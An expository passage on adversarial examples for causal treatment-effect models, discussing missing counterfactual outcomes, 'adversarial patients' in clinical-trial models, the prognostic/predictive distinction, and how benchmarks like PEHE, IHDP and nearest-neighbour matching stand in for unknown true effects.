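People can say what an altered photograph shows by looking at it, as the panel did in the experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues. But if someone changes one blood-test value in a patient's record, a doctor who reads the altered record can only make another prediction. If no patient who fits the new record has received either treatment, the factual outcome is missing as well.

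The right answer depends on what the alteration represents. If someone mistyped or falsified the value, the patient still has the same $Y_1$ and $Y_0$. The reference is then the original patient's pair of outcomes, as in the corrupted-instance definition. Truth proximity holds automatically, but we observe at most one of the two outcomes. If the altered record describes a different patient, the error-region definition uses that patient's own outcomes. Copying the first patient's labels then requires truth proximity to hold for both outcomes, with and without the drug.

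For individual outcomes, that assumption fails even when the record is unchanged. Two patients drawn at random from the 60/40 group have identical records, but they share both outcomes only if they fall in the same row of the table. The probability of this is the sum of the squared shares, $4a^2 - 2a + 0.52$, which is at most 0.52 over the permitted range of $a$. If a pair of outcomes cannot safely be copied between patients with the same record, there is little reason to copy it to a patient with a slightly different one.

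Truth proximity is more believable for averages, since a tiny change in a blood test will usually go with a tiny change in recovery rates. But the effect is the difference between two rates, and small changes in each can add up. If the recovery rate with the drug falls from 60% to 55% and the rate without it rises from 40% to 45%, each has moved by 5 percentage points but the effect has halved. If both rates fell by 10 points instead, the effect would still be 20 points, although the correct outputs for both heads would have changed. Anyone who assumes truth proximity for such a model therefore has to say whether it applies to each rate or only to the difference between them.

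The altered record may also combine values that never occur together in the data. Then there are no observed outcomes to average, and its "true" average comes entirely from assumptions about how smoothly recovery rates vary.

### The individual effect or the conditional average?

Suppose a model returns exactly 0.2 for everyone in the 60/40 group. Its error is zero if the truth is the conditional average effect. If the truth is the individual effect, the model is wrong about every patient, because an individual effect can only be −1, 0 or 1. The squared error is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for a patient whom the drug helps, $1.2^2 = 1.44$ for one whom it harms, and $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for anyone else. The mean squared error is therefore

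$$0.64(0.6 - a) + 1.44(0.4 - a) + 0.04(2a) = 0.96 - 2a$$

which is 0.16 when $a = 0.4$ and 0.96 when $a = 0$. The data are equally compatible with both figures and everything in between, so we cannot say whether the model's error is small or six times as large.

This is less of a problem when comparing models. A model that returned another number $p$ would have a mean squared error of $0.96 - 2a + (p - 0.2)^2$. The unknown $a$ does not depend on $p$, so 0.2 is the best single prediction whichever effect we take as the truth. Tran and colleagues report that, in general, the best estimator of the conditional average effect is also the best estimator of the individual effect in mean squared error. Developers can therefore target the conditional average without increasing the mean squared error, even if they care about the individual effect.

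Whether an input is an adversarial example, however, depends on the model's error on that one input. Suppose an attacker slightly alters the patient's record and the prediction moves from 0.2 to 0.7, while the patient and the conditional average effect stay the same. Measured against the conditional average effect, the error rises from 0 to 0.5, but if the drug helps this patient, the error in the individual effect falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The drug helps somewhere between 20% and 60% of the patients, and nobody knows which ones.

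The two effects can differ even more when outcomes are not limited to two values. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, simulated people with a recorded feature $x$ and an unrecorded feature $z$, and set the treatment's effect on each person to $1 + x + z$. In one setting, the two features were negatively correlated and only $x$ influenced who got the treatment, so there was no hidden confounding. The conditional average effect was $1 + 0.1x$, which is close to 1 for everybody, and a regression estimated it well, with a mean squared error of about 0.01. But the distributions he used imply that the treatment harmed about 36% of these people, and that even the exact conditional average would have a mean squared error of 8.19 as an estimate of their individual effects. The estimate of the conditional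 average became poor only when Vegetabile let $z$ influence who got the treatment, in a setting where the features were positively correlated. Its error then rose to 5.7.

If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the average effect is also each person's effect, and there is no need to choose between the two. Holland calls this the constant effect assumption and suggests a partial check: divide the population into groups and see whether the average effect varies between them. The assumption can't hold in the 60/40 example, because no patient can have an effect of 0.2. The check can also miss wide differences between individuals, as in Vegetabile's simulation, where grouping people by $x$ would reveal almost no variation. Holland warns that without a constant effect, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

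The conditional average has its own weakness as a standard of truth, because it depends on which features someone chose to record. In another of Vegetabile's examples, a randomised experiment, the individual effect is $x_1^2 - x_2^2 + z^2 + 1$, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For a person with $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, the conditional average effect is 5 in a study that records only the first feature and −1 in a study that records only the second. The person's individual effect is $1 + z^2$, which is at least 1. Both averages are correct for the groups they describe. So a model that exactly matches the conditional average from one hospital's records can recommend against a treatment that another hospital's records favour, even though neither hospital has made an estimation error.

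### Dawid's objection

A more radical response is to stop asking about the missing outcome. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes, so nobody can check assumptions about them, even when the conclusions depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of a treatment, and offered an approach based on decision analysis instead. In the 60/40 example, a patient who wants to recover needs to know only that the chances are 60% with the drug and 40% without it, so the value of $a$ doesn't affect the choice. On this view, a definition of error that depends on $a$ is defective, because the same model would be judged differently in two states of the world that no trial can distinguish.

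In *Comment*, a reply printed with Dawid's paper, Pearl defends counterfactuals as shorthand for predictions. For him, saying that aspirin cured someone's headache means predicting that aspirin will probably help the same person next time. Researchers could test this by following people through repeated headaches and checking whether those who had one good experience with aspirin benefit more than average later. The test assumes that the person does not change in the meantime, which Pearl regards as testable in principle. He also rejects the charge that a fixed pair of outcomes is "fatalistic", meaning that it treats each person's reaction as predetermined. He argues that the pair depends on everything that might affect the reaction, including events after the treatment.

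Pearl's test seems a good answer for headaches but a poor one for an operation that a patient has only once, because there is no later episode to check the prediction against. In another reply in the same journal, James Robins and Sander Greenland objected that Dawid had looked only at randomised experiments in which everyone takes the assigned treatment. Later work brought the two sides closer on averages. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) reformulates a more recent version of Dawid's theory and shows that it corresponds to an approach based on potential outcomes. Williamson (2024) goes further in Dawid's direction and treats causal inference as predicting what will happen to a finite population under each treatment, without untestable assumptions.

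The dispute is sharper over decisions about patients. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Stephen Senn call proposals by Pearl and others to base treatment on individual counterfactuals "dangerously misguided". In the 60/40 example, suppose a hospital committee counts each patient harmed as twice as bad as each patient helped is good. The drug's score is then $(0.6 - a) - 2(0.4 - a) = a - 0.2$, and its sign depends on $a$, which nobody can find out. If recovery means survival and the committee withholds the drug because it decides that $a$ is below 0.2, 20 more patients in every hundred will die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general point that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen on counterfactual grounds will usually let more people die than one chosen on the observable rates. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives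 on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud analysed their critics' examples and concluded that both camps would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

The missing label also may not exist. Calling it missing suggests that the patient either would or would not have recovered without the drug, a principle philosophers call conditional excluded middle, and that we cannot see which. In *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, Lin (2024) first defends the principle because the successful potential outcomes framework relies on it, then challenges that defence with a revised version of the framework. If recovery is partly a matter of chance and the principle is false, there is no individual label to observe.

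### Where both outcomes are available

In a computer simulation, the programmer can generate a patient, compute the outcome with and without treatment, then change a feature and compute both again. This provides all the labels for both original and altered records, as long as the program uses the same random draws in each run. With fresh draws, the difference between two runs would reflect chance as well as the effect. The results apply to real patients only if the simulated ones resemble them, and Tran and colleagues warn that performance on synthetic data may not carry over. A programmer who wants to imitate the 60/40 trial must also choose a value for the unknown $a$, and that choice determines whether a perfect model's error against individual effects is 0.16 or 0.96.

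Some physical systems let you observe both outcomes without a simulation. Holland's example is a light switch, which you can flick on and then off. This works if the lamp responds the same way whenever you try it, which Holland calls temporal stability, and if the first trial doesn't affect the second, which he calls causal transience. He notes that these assumptions would look doubtful if the light had been flickering for no apparent reason. A laboratory can also prepare two specimens as nearly identical as possible and treat only one, if it assumes that both would respond alike. An experimenter who controls the equipment can usually try the altered input as well as the original. Dawid and Senn likewise make an exception for deterministic systems that are fully understood.

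In a crossover trial, each patient takes the drug during one period and goes without it during another. This design suits a chronic condition with recurring attacks. It requires the patient's condition to be stable and the drug's effect to wear off between periods.

Even if both assumptions hold, a single crossover can mislead. Suppose that every patient has a 60% chance of recovering from each attack with the drug and a 40% chance without it, independently of other attacks. Then 36% of patients will recover only in the period with the drug and 16% only in the period without it, which matches the middle column of the table. Repeating both periods would distinguish the two explanations. Patients with fixed responses would show the same pattern again, while under chance only 36% of those who seemed to benefit the first time would seem to benefit again.

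A crossover trial, which might give a patient the drug in March and withhold it in June, can supply the missing outcome in that patient's original label for some conditions. It cannot do so when the outcome is a cure or a death, which happens only once. It also cannot label an altered record that makes the patient ten years younger, because researchers cannot change the patient's age to match.

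## How does the definition carry over to a model with two outcomes per patient?

One approach is to write the definitions as if both outcomes were known, then see how much of them is usable when one is missing. Papangelou, Sechidis and colleagues (2018) did this in *Toward an Understanding of Adversarial Examples in Clinical Trials* and called the altered inputs "adversarial patients".

Papangelou and colleagues were more worried about accidents than about attackers. Goodfellow's definition requires someone to have designed the input, but an adversarial patient may be a real person with an unusual combination of characteristics who happens to resemble a patient the model handles well. The researchers wanted to find such cases in advance and use them as warnings.

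The model is a network with shared layers and two heads, like TARNet. Its outputs $f(x,1)$ and $f(x,0)$ are probabilities of a good outcome, and the predicted outcome $h(x,t)$ is 1 if $f(x,t)$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The data come from a randomised trial, which rules out hidden confounding.

### One adversarial patient for each outcome

Definition 1 in the paper applies the standard formula to each head separately. For $t = 1$ and for $t = 0$, the adversarial patient is the nearest input on which the model gets that outcome wrong:

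$$x^{adv}_t = \arg\min_{x'} \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x', t) \neq y_t$$

Each head has its own decision boundary, so a patient has two adversarial versions, which may lie in different directions. A slightly lower birth weight might flip the predicted outcome with treatment but not the one without. In both cases the reference answer is the original patient's outcome, so this is a corrupted-instance definition and relies on truth proximity for the outcome under attack.

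As with images, the fast gradient sign method is a quick way to find such inputs. The loss for each head is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome. Because a single record feeds both heads, Papangelou and colleagues also defined a joint loss:

$$J_{joint} = \pi \, J(f(x,1), y_1) + (1 - \pi) \, J(f(x,0), y_0)$$

The weight $\pi$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\pi = 1$ the attack concerns only the treated head, and at $\pi = 0$ only the untreated one. They conjectured that $\pi$ could give more weight to the outcome where a mistake does more damage.

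Following the gradient of the joint loss pushes each head's predicted probability of a good outcome down if the true outcome is good, and up if it is bad. The push is stronger on a head that is less confident of the correct answer. Take a patient who recovers only with the treatment, and suppose the model predicts 0.9 with treatment and 0.2 without. The treated head's loss rises at a rate of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, as its output falls. The untreated head's loss rises at a rate of 1/0.8, or 1.25, as its output rises. With $\pi = 1/2$, the attack therefore puts slightly more weight on the untreated head. Some feature changes worsen both predictions, while others worsen one and improve the other. In the second case, the attack follows the net effect on the joint loss.

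### A wrong effect without a wrong outcome

Suppose the model gives this patient 0.9 and 0.2, and gives a very similar patient, who also recovers only with the treatment, 0.6 and 0.4. All four predicted outcomes are correct, since 0.6 is still above one half and 0.4 is below it, so there is no problem under Definition 1. But the predicted effect falls from 0.7 to 0.2, while the true effect is 1 for both patients, so the squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.64.

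Papangelou and colleagues use this example to argue that counterfactual models have a kind of adversarial input that ordinary classifiers don't. How much such an input matters depends on what someone does with the predicted effect. A doctor who prescribes the drug whenever the predicted effect is positive would treat both patients. If the drug has serious side effects and the doctor prescribes it only when the predicted effect is above 0.5, only the first patient would get it.

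An alteration can also make both predicted outcomes wrong without changing the predicted effect. Suppose a patient would recover either way, and an alteration moves the predictions from 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.45 and 0.40. Both predicted outcomes are now wrong, but the predicted effect is still 0.05. Attacks on the effect therefore need a separate definition from attacks on the outcomes.

Definition 2 looks for the largest error in the effect among all inputs within a distance $\theta$ of the original, a region written $R(x, \theta)$:

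$$x^{adv}_{ITE} = \arg\max_{x' \in R(x,\theta)} \left\{ (y_1 - y_0) - \left[ f(x',1) - f(x',0) \right] \right\}^2$$

The subscript stands for "individual treatment effect". The quantity in the formula is one patient's contribution to the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect (PEHE). Despite its name, PEHE is an error measure, the mean squared difference between true and predicted effects.

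The two definitions use different reference answers, and they also differ in whether the model has to make a mistake. Under Definition 1, an input is adversarial only if the model gets it wrong. Under Definition 2, the adversarial input is the point in a region where the error is largest. Every region has such a point, even if the error there is hardly larger than at the original, so finding an adversarial patient under Definition 2 is no evidence that the model is fragile. To judge that, one has to look at how much the error grew or whether a decision changed.

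Up to a constant, the gradient for Definition 2 is the model's current error (the predicted effect minus the true effect) times the difference between the gradients of the two heads. Both outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so if the true effect is 1, the predicted effect is always too low, and the attack lowers it further. If the true effect is −1, the predicted effect is always too high, and the attack raises it further. In both cases the attack pushes each head in the same direction as the joint-loss attack would, but it weights the heads equally.

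The two attacks diverge when the treatment makes no difference, $y_1 = y_0$. Consider a patient who would recover either way and predictions of 0.8 with the treatment and 0.7 without it. The joint-loss attack lowers both outputs, perhaps to 0.7 and 0.6, and the predicted effect stays at 0.1. The attack on the effect pushes it further from zero by raising the first output and lowering the second. At 0.9 and 0.6, the model predicts an effect of 0.3, three times as large as before, for a treatment that does nothing for this patient. Meanwhile its prediction of the outcome with treatment has improved. (If the model had predicted an effect of exactly zero, the gradient would vanish, and the fast gradient sign method would have no direction to follow even if a nearby record had a large predicted effect.)

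Papangelou and colleagues end up with four kinds of adversarial patient:

- one that causes an error about the outcome with the treatment, such as chemotherapy, whatever happens to the other prediction;
- one that causes an error about the outcome under the baseline option, such as standard care;
- a family that increases the joint loss, with a different member for each value of $\pi$;
- one that maximises the error in the predicted effect, which may change who gets treated.

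The paper defines the individual treatment effect as an expected difference between the two outcomes, which is the conditional average effect, but the reference answer in Definition 2 is a single patient's $y_1 - y_0$. In the earlier example, a hundred patients have identical records, and the drug cures 70 of them and makes no difference to the other 30. A model that predicts an effect of 0.7 for all of them has the conditional average exactly right. Under Definition 2, the attack would lower the prediction for the 70 and raise it for the 30, so patients with identical records would have opposite adversarial versions. If the reference were the conditional average, all hundred would have the same adversarial version.

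### What is left when one outcome is missing

In a real trial, Papangelou and colleagues could confidently attack only the prediction of the factual outcome. For a treated patient, $y_1$ is recorded, so an algorithm can search for nearby inputs on which the treated head predicts $y_1$ incorrectly. To find them, they took repeated small steps of the fast gradient sign method, moving the input back into the permitted region whenever a step took it outside.

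For the other head, a researcher can still compute the change that most raises the prediction and the change that most lowers it. If the head's output varies near the patient, one of these changes is the attack, but the researcher cannot tell which without the missing outcome. For attacks on the effect, the study replaced the missing outcome with the observed outcome of the most similar patient who had received the opposite treatment.

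Papangelou and colleagues compared the different attacks in a simulation, where both outcomes are available for each patient. Each simulated patient has 15 independent, normally distributed features, a few of which affect the outcome. The treatment has an effect only in the subgroup where one feature is below 0.545 and another is above −0.545, which contains half the patients. In that subgroup, it adds 2 to the log-odds of a good outcome, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The researchers generated 2,000 patients, used half for training and a quarter each for validation and testing, and averaged the results over 100 realisations of the outcomes.

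They attacked the factual loss, the error in the true effect, and an approximation of that error based on similar patients. Inputs that maximised the error in the effect could also raise the factual loss, and vice versa, but only slightly, because they often did not push the patient across the decision boundary. Some attacks on the effect made the model more confident of a factual outcome that it had predicted correctly. For example, if the patient with predictions of 0.8 and 0.7 received the treatment, the factual prediction improves from 0.8 to 0.9 while the predicted effect gets worse. Someone who checked only factual outcomes would conclude that the alteration had helped.

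### Three measurements in a child's record

The study's other dataset comes from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a randomised experiment on whether specialist home visits improve children's cognitive test scores. It has 985 subjects and 25 features of the children and their mothers, 6 continuous and 19 binary. The features are real, but Papangelou and colleagues generated the outcomes 1,000 times from a formula by the statistician Jennifer Hill, converted to give a good or a bad outcome.

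To keep the altered records believable, only birth weight, head circumference and the mother's age were changed, and each was rounded to a value it could take. Small changes to these features were enough to produce errors about the factual outcome. For example, one child received the home visits and had a bad outcome, but when two of the features changed slightly, the model predicted a good outcome with the visits.

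The effect on a decision depends on the unobserved outcome. If the child would also have done badly without the visits, the visits were ineffective, but the alteration makes them look essential, and a correct decision not to treat might become "treat". If the child would have done well without them, the visits were harmful, but the alteration makes them look unnecessary, and the decision might become "no further action required".

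The example shows that the prediction is fragile. It is weaker evidence that the model is wrong about the altered child, because it compares the prediction with the original child's outcome. Hill's formula could also supply the altered child's own outcome, which the error-region definition requires as the reference answer. The features were chosen for plausibility, but a rounded birth weight is plausible only when considered separately from the child's other features. Papangelou and colleagues list medically plausible adversarial patients among the problems they left open.

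### Features that should not change the effect

We can detect some errors in a predicted effect without knowing either patient's missing outcome. To do so, we need a distinction from medicine between prognostic and predictive features. A prognostic feature affects how a patient fares whatever the treatment, and a predictive feature affects how much the treatment helps. Despite the names, both kinds help to predict the outcome, and a feature can be both. In *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers*, Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2018) cite a finding that doctors routinely used a patient's gender and tumour type to choose a treatment for non-small-cell lung cancer, although both features are prognostic rather than predictive.

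In the simplest case, the expected outcome has the form

$$f(x, T) = u(x) + z(x)\,T$$

where $u$ contains the prognostic features and $z$ the predictive ones. The effect is $f(x,1) - f(x,0) = z(x)$, because $u(x)$ cancels. Two patients who differ only in features that appear in $u$ but not in $z$ therefore have the same true effect. If a model predicts different effects for them, it must be wrong about at least one, and we know this without knowing the effect for either.

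A model with two heads can easily break this rule. Suppose age is only prognostic, and each year of age lowers both outcomes by 0.50 points. If the treated head learns a slope of −0.48 and the untreated head a slope of −0.52, these small errors do not cancel, and the predicted effect grows by 0.04 points for every year of age.

Papangelou and colleagues tested the rule on subgroup identification, which means finding the patients who benefit most from a treatment. Their model put a patient in the subgroup if the predicted effect exceeded a threshold, and they varied the threshold to compare how many true members and how many outsiders it included. They then altered the patients while keeping the predictive features fixed, both in the simulation above and in a second version where the two features that define the subgroup have no other influence on the outcome. In both, the alterations caused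 the model to remove members and admit outsiders, and its performance moved towards that of random guessing. Attacks on the effect reduced performance more than attacks on the factual outcome.

However, the simulation adds prognostic and predictive contributions on the log-odds scale, while the predicted effect is a difference of probabilities, so the prognostic part doesn't cancel. Suppose a member of the subgroup has log-odds of −1 without treatment. The chance of a good outcome is 27% without treatment and 73% with it, so the effect is 0.46. If a change in purely prognostic features raises the log-odds without treatment to 1, the chances become 73% and 95%, and the true effect falls to 0.22. A perfect model would have to change its predicted effect to match, and the rule as stated would count that change as an error.

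The subgroup result mostly holds despite this objection. The true effect is zero for everyone outside the subgroup and positive for everyone inside it, so a perfect model could separate the two groups however the prognostic features varied. The objection is more serious for anyone who uses the rule to measure how far a predicted effect may move. They would need to compare log-odds or work out how much change in the probabilities is legitimate.

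### Training on adversarial patients

Papangelou and colleagues also used adversarial patients to train the network, giving the original and altered records equal weight. They held the two most predictive features constant and altered the rest, aiming some attacks at the factual outcome and others at the approximate effect. Networks trained this way estimated the effect with less error and identified the subgroup better. They interpret the training as a regulariser, which discourages the network from fitting accidental patterns in the data.

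That is a reasonable interpretation, but the trained network was also told which two features to leave alone, which an ordinary network is not, and some of the improvement may come from this. Applying the rule to factual outcomes is also odd, because a prognostic feature ought to change both predicted outcomes, and only their difference should stay the same. Copying the original outcome to a record with different prognostic values is defensible only when the changes are small. The attacks and the training method were simple even for 2018, and the paper describes them as purely illustrative, so I would not read the results as a guide to how current models behave.

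### Where the knowledge about features comes from

Applying the rule requires knowing which features modify the treatment effect. Papangelou and colleagues suggest asking experts or deriving a ranking from data, and add that trial designers often know at least some of the prognostic features. Sechidis and colleagues, an overlapping group, had published a ranking method a few months earlier. It scores each feature by how much information, in bits, the treatment gives about the outcome once the feature is known (conditional mutual information). A refined version, INFO+, scores features in pairs to account for interactions and overlap between them.

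Such a score can make a prognostic feature look predictive. Suppose a coin flip decides who gets treated, and half of the patients have a mild form of a disease. Treatment raises the recovery rate from 70% to 90% in mild cases and from 10% to 30% in severe ones. Severity is only prognostic here, because the effect is the same in both groups, whether measured in percentage points (20) or as a change in log-odds. But the basic score is about 0.047 bits for severity and 0.029 bits for a feature unrelated to the outcome. Severity scores higher because knowing it removes some of the variation in outcomes, which makes the treatment's contribution easier to see.

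The problem disappears in this example if the treatment has no effect. Papangelou's 2021 thesis, *Assessing Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, simulates that case. INFO+ ranked features much as random selection would, while Virtual Twins, which predicts both outcomes and then looks for features related to their difference, tended to rank prognostic features highest. A two-headed network also computes the effect as a difference between predictions, so this is some evidence that the weakness is not limited to neural networks. INFO+ was also sensitive to how patients came to be treated, and the thesis proposes propensity-score corrections for data from outside randomised trials.

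Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, tested the confusion between the two kinds of feature more directly. Because every important feature in the standard IHDP simulation is both prognostic and predictive, they instead took real features from four datasets and generated outcomes in which separate sets of features played the two roles. The contributions add up on the outcome's own scale, so the prognostic part cancels exactly in the treatment effect and the problem with log-odds does not arise. For each model, they then measured what share of the predicted effect's sensitivity was to the predictive features.

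When the predictive features had only a weak influence, all the models attributed less of the effect to them, partly because they attributed some of it to prognostic features instead. A single network with the treatment as one more input generally did worst at this, while TARNet did about as well as the remaining methods. Yet the single network had the lowest error in the estimated effect (PEHE) when the predictive influence was weak, because the true effects were then near zero and so were its predictions. A model can therefore have a low PEHE while relying on the wrong features. These results are averages over test patients rather than searches for the worst nearby input, so they support the explanation of why adversarial patients exist but don't measure how large the errors on such patients can be.

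### A later attack that needs no label

*Robustness-enhanced Uplift Modeling with Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack for online marketing, without citing the 2018 paper. Marketers use "uplift" for the effect of an incentive, such as a coupon, on a customer. The attack looks for a small change to a customer's record that moves the predicted uplift as far as possible from the model's prediction on the original record. This applies the prediction-change definition to an effect, so it doesn't require knowing either outcome.

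Papangelou and colleagues held the predictive features fixed and altered the others, so a change in the predicted effect was suspect. Sun and colleagues do nearly the reverse. They train part of their system to select the features most useful for predicting responses and uplift, and alter only those. Some of these will be predictive features, so altering them may change the true effect. Training a model to ignore small changes in them is sensible if the changes are noise, but it could also make the model miss real differences between customers.

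They tested the method in a randomised experiment with more than 3.6 million users of a short-video platform. The treatment was high-clarity video and the outcome was viewing time. They scored models with the Qini coefficient, which is higher when a model ranks the most responsive users first. Their method scored 2.44, compared with 2.18 for the best alternative and 2.11 for the same method without its adversarial part. On a second measure of ranking, with users in five groups, it scored 0.69 and a simpler method scored 0.77. They had tuned their settings on the Qini coefficient, which may explain part of the difference. On a version of the IHDP data with 747 children, the method's lead on the Qini coefficient was smaller than the reported variation.

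There is less evidence on robustness itself. Sun and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the continuous features, retrained the models on the noisy data, and found that their method's ranking of users was more stable than the ordinary model's. This experiment tests retraining under random noise, not resistance to a deliberate attack. Stability alone would also be a poor goal, because a model that predicted the same uplift for every user would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues raised the same objection to prediction change.

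## What can stand in for the missing true answer?

Sun and colleagues could attack their marketing model without knowing either outcome because they compared its predictions only with each other. To show that a predicted effect is wrong, a researcher needs something outside the model to compare it with. Observed outcomes are an unreliable standard for this, because a model can predict outcomes well and effects badly. In the earlier group, 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it, so the conditional average effect is 0.2. A model that outputs 0.65 and 0.35 is within 5 percentage points on both rates but predicts an effect of 0.3. A model that outputs 0.75 and 0.55 is off by 15 points on both rates but gets the effect exactly right, because the errors cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. Curth and van der Schaar (2023) give the general form of this example in *In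 Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*. *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) warns that choosing a model by its error on observed outcomes can lead to poor effect estimates.

Researchers have used four substitutes for the true answer: simulated outcomes, the outcome of a similar patient, a number that equals the effect on average, and the model's own prediction before the alteration.

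### Simulated outcomes

If a program generates both outcomes for every patient, a researcher can average the model's squared errors. This average is the PEHE:

$$\text{PEHE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\tau(x_i) - \tau(x_i)\right]^2$$

Many papers report its square root under the same name. Most use semi-synthetic data, in which the features come from real people and the outcomes from a formula.

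In the benchmark by Crabbé and colleagues, a program picks three separate sets of features at random. The first contributes equally to both outcomes, the second only to the outcome without treatment, and the third only to the outcome with it. After computing both outcomes for a person, the program draws a treatment at random, adds noise to the matching outcome and hides the other. The model trains on these incomplete records, and the researcher compares its predictions with the differences between the two computed outcomes. Because the program adds noise only after computing the outcomes, people with the same features have the same effect, so each individual effect equals the conditional average.

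PEHE has two meanings, which can give different scores when individual effects in a simulation differ from the conditional average. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) measures error against each person's own $Y_1 - Y_0$ and notes that the common version uses the conditional average. In the 60/40 group, a model that predicts 0.2 for everyone has a PEHE of zero under the common version and between 0.16 and 0.96 under the individual version. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit that generates a simulated twin for each unit, also scores models against individual effects, and reports values of 0.49 and 0.43 for TARNet in two settings. Part of such a score may be variation that no model could predict from the features. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) still remind readers that a conditional average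 is not one person's effect.

Simulation is the only one of the four substitutes that reliably gives the correct effect for an altered record. But someone has to invent the outcomes, and the choice of formula can decide which model wins. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, showed this with the usual version of the IHDP data, the records of infants and home visits. It generates the expected outcomes as

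$$\mu_0(x) = \exp\big((x + A)\beta\big), \qquad \mu_1(x) = x\beta - \omega$$

where $\mu_0$ is the outcome without the visits and $\mu_1$ the outcome with them. Each run draws new weights $\beta$, most of them zero. $A$ is a fixed offset, and $\omega$ sets the average effect among treated children to 4. The effect is a straight line minus an exponential curve, which is hard to learn directly. TARNet, which learns the two outcomes, had a lower error on these data than causal forest, a method that estimates the effect directly from many decision trees.

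They then added $\mu_0$ to the treated outcome and changed nothing else. The exponential now cancels, so the effect is $x\beta - \omega$, which is linear in $x$. Causal forest became the most accurate method throughout, and almost every conclusion about which methods were better reversed. There is no reason to think either formula describes real children better than the other. Jennifer Hill wrote the original as one of several formulas for comparing methods and wasn't trying to imitate a particular real response.

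The usual practice of averaging errors across runs makes this worse. Across 100 runs of the IHDP simulation, the standard deviation of the true effect ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. Errors are much larger in the runs with a large spread, so a few of those runs dominate a simple average. This hides the fact that the forest methods did better than the networks in many of the runs with a small spread.

A second benchmark, ACIC2016, favoured forests. Its designers converted 27 count features into two-valued features before generating the outcomes, but the models received the original counts. This setup suits decision trees, which split on thresholds. When Curth and van der Schaar gave the models the converted features, the forests' errors did not change and the networks' errors fell substantially.

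Researchers still use IHDP widely. *Uncertainty-Guided LLM Semantic Augmentation for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) reports PEHE on IHDP and one other semi-synthetic dataset, but uses ranking measures for two datasets without known individual effects. In *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, Panagopoulos (2026) compared 19 methods on 112 semi-simulated and 5 real datasets to see whether the two kinds of measure lead to the same choice of model. The method with the best PEHE came 13th on average when methods were ranked by the effect among the fifth of people each placed highest, and about 12th on the Qini coefficient. A method drawn at random would average 10th.

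That result is weaker evidence against PEHE than it seems. The averages appear to come from a single selected method, a network called DragonNet, on three families of benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.355 among the ranking measures themselves, compared with 0.256 between them and the measures that use simulated effects. Some disagreement between the two kinds of measures is also expected, because a model can rank people correctly while getting the size of every effect wrong.

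Panagopoulos's other finding, that the order of the methods on semi-simulated data did not carry over to real data even with the same ranking measures, is more worrying for simulated benchmarks. In one case, he used two versions of an advertising dataset with the same features and treatments, one with real outcomes and one with simulated outcomes. A different method came first in each, but he also changed the measures, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the outcomes.

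### The nearest patient with the other treatment

Shalit and colleagues describe an approximation to PEHE for real data. For each person $i$, it finds the most similar person $j(i)$ who had the other treatment, and uses that person's outcome in place of the missing one:

$$D_i = (2T_i - 1)(Y_i - Y_{j(i)}), \qquad \text{PEHE}_{nn} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\hat\tau(x_i) - D_i\big)^2$$

The factor $2T_i - 1$ is 1 for a treated person and −1 for an untreated one, so $D_i$ is always a treated outcome minus an untreated outcome.

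Even perfect matches do not reveal individual effects. In the 60/40 group, everyone has a match with an identical record. In 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, the treated patient recovers and the untreated one does not. The reverse happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the average difference is 0.2, which is correct. But a model that predicts 0.2 for everyone gets a score of 0.48, even though its error against the conditional average is zero. The 0.48 equals its error against individual effects if each patient's two outcomes are independent, which the matching does not test.

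The 0.48 would not matter much in a comparison of models, since every model's score includes it. Poor overlap is a more serious problem. Suppose the severity of a disease runs from 0 to 10, and doctors give a drug to everyone above 5 and nobody else. A patient of severity $s$ has a health score of $100 - 5s$ without the drug and 10 points more with it. A treated patient of severity 9 scores 65. The nearest untreated patient has severity 5 and scores 75, so the drug appears to have lowered the treated patient's score by 10 points. A model that correctly predicts a gain of 10 gets a squared error of 400 for this patient, while a model that predicts a loss of 10 gets zero. Collecting more patients would not help, because any new untreated patients would also have severity 5 or less.

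The IHDP benchmark has a milder form of this problem. The original trial was randomised, but Hill removed the treated children of nonwhite mothers to make the groups differ, which left 139 treated and 608 untreated children. An untreated child of a nonwhite mother can therefore be compared only with a treated child of a white mother. Shalit and colleagues still used the approximation to choose their model's settings on these data.

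Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Potential of Robustness in Selecting Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimators*, measured how much this matters for choosing a model. They generated 100 datasets, trained 36 effect estimators on each, and used various criteria to select among them. A criterion's regret is the error of the selected estimator minus the error of the best one available. The regret of nearest-neighbour matching averaged 13 when treatment was assigned at random, 62 when it depended on the features, and 69 when it depended on them more strongly. Matching did avoid the worst estimators, since selecting an estimator at random gave an average regret in the thousands.

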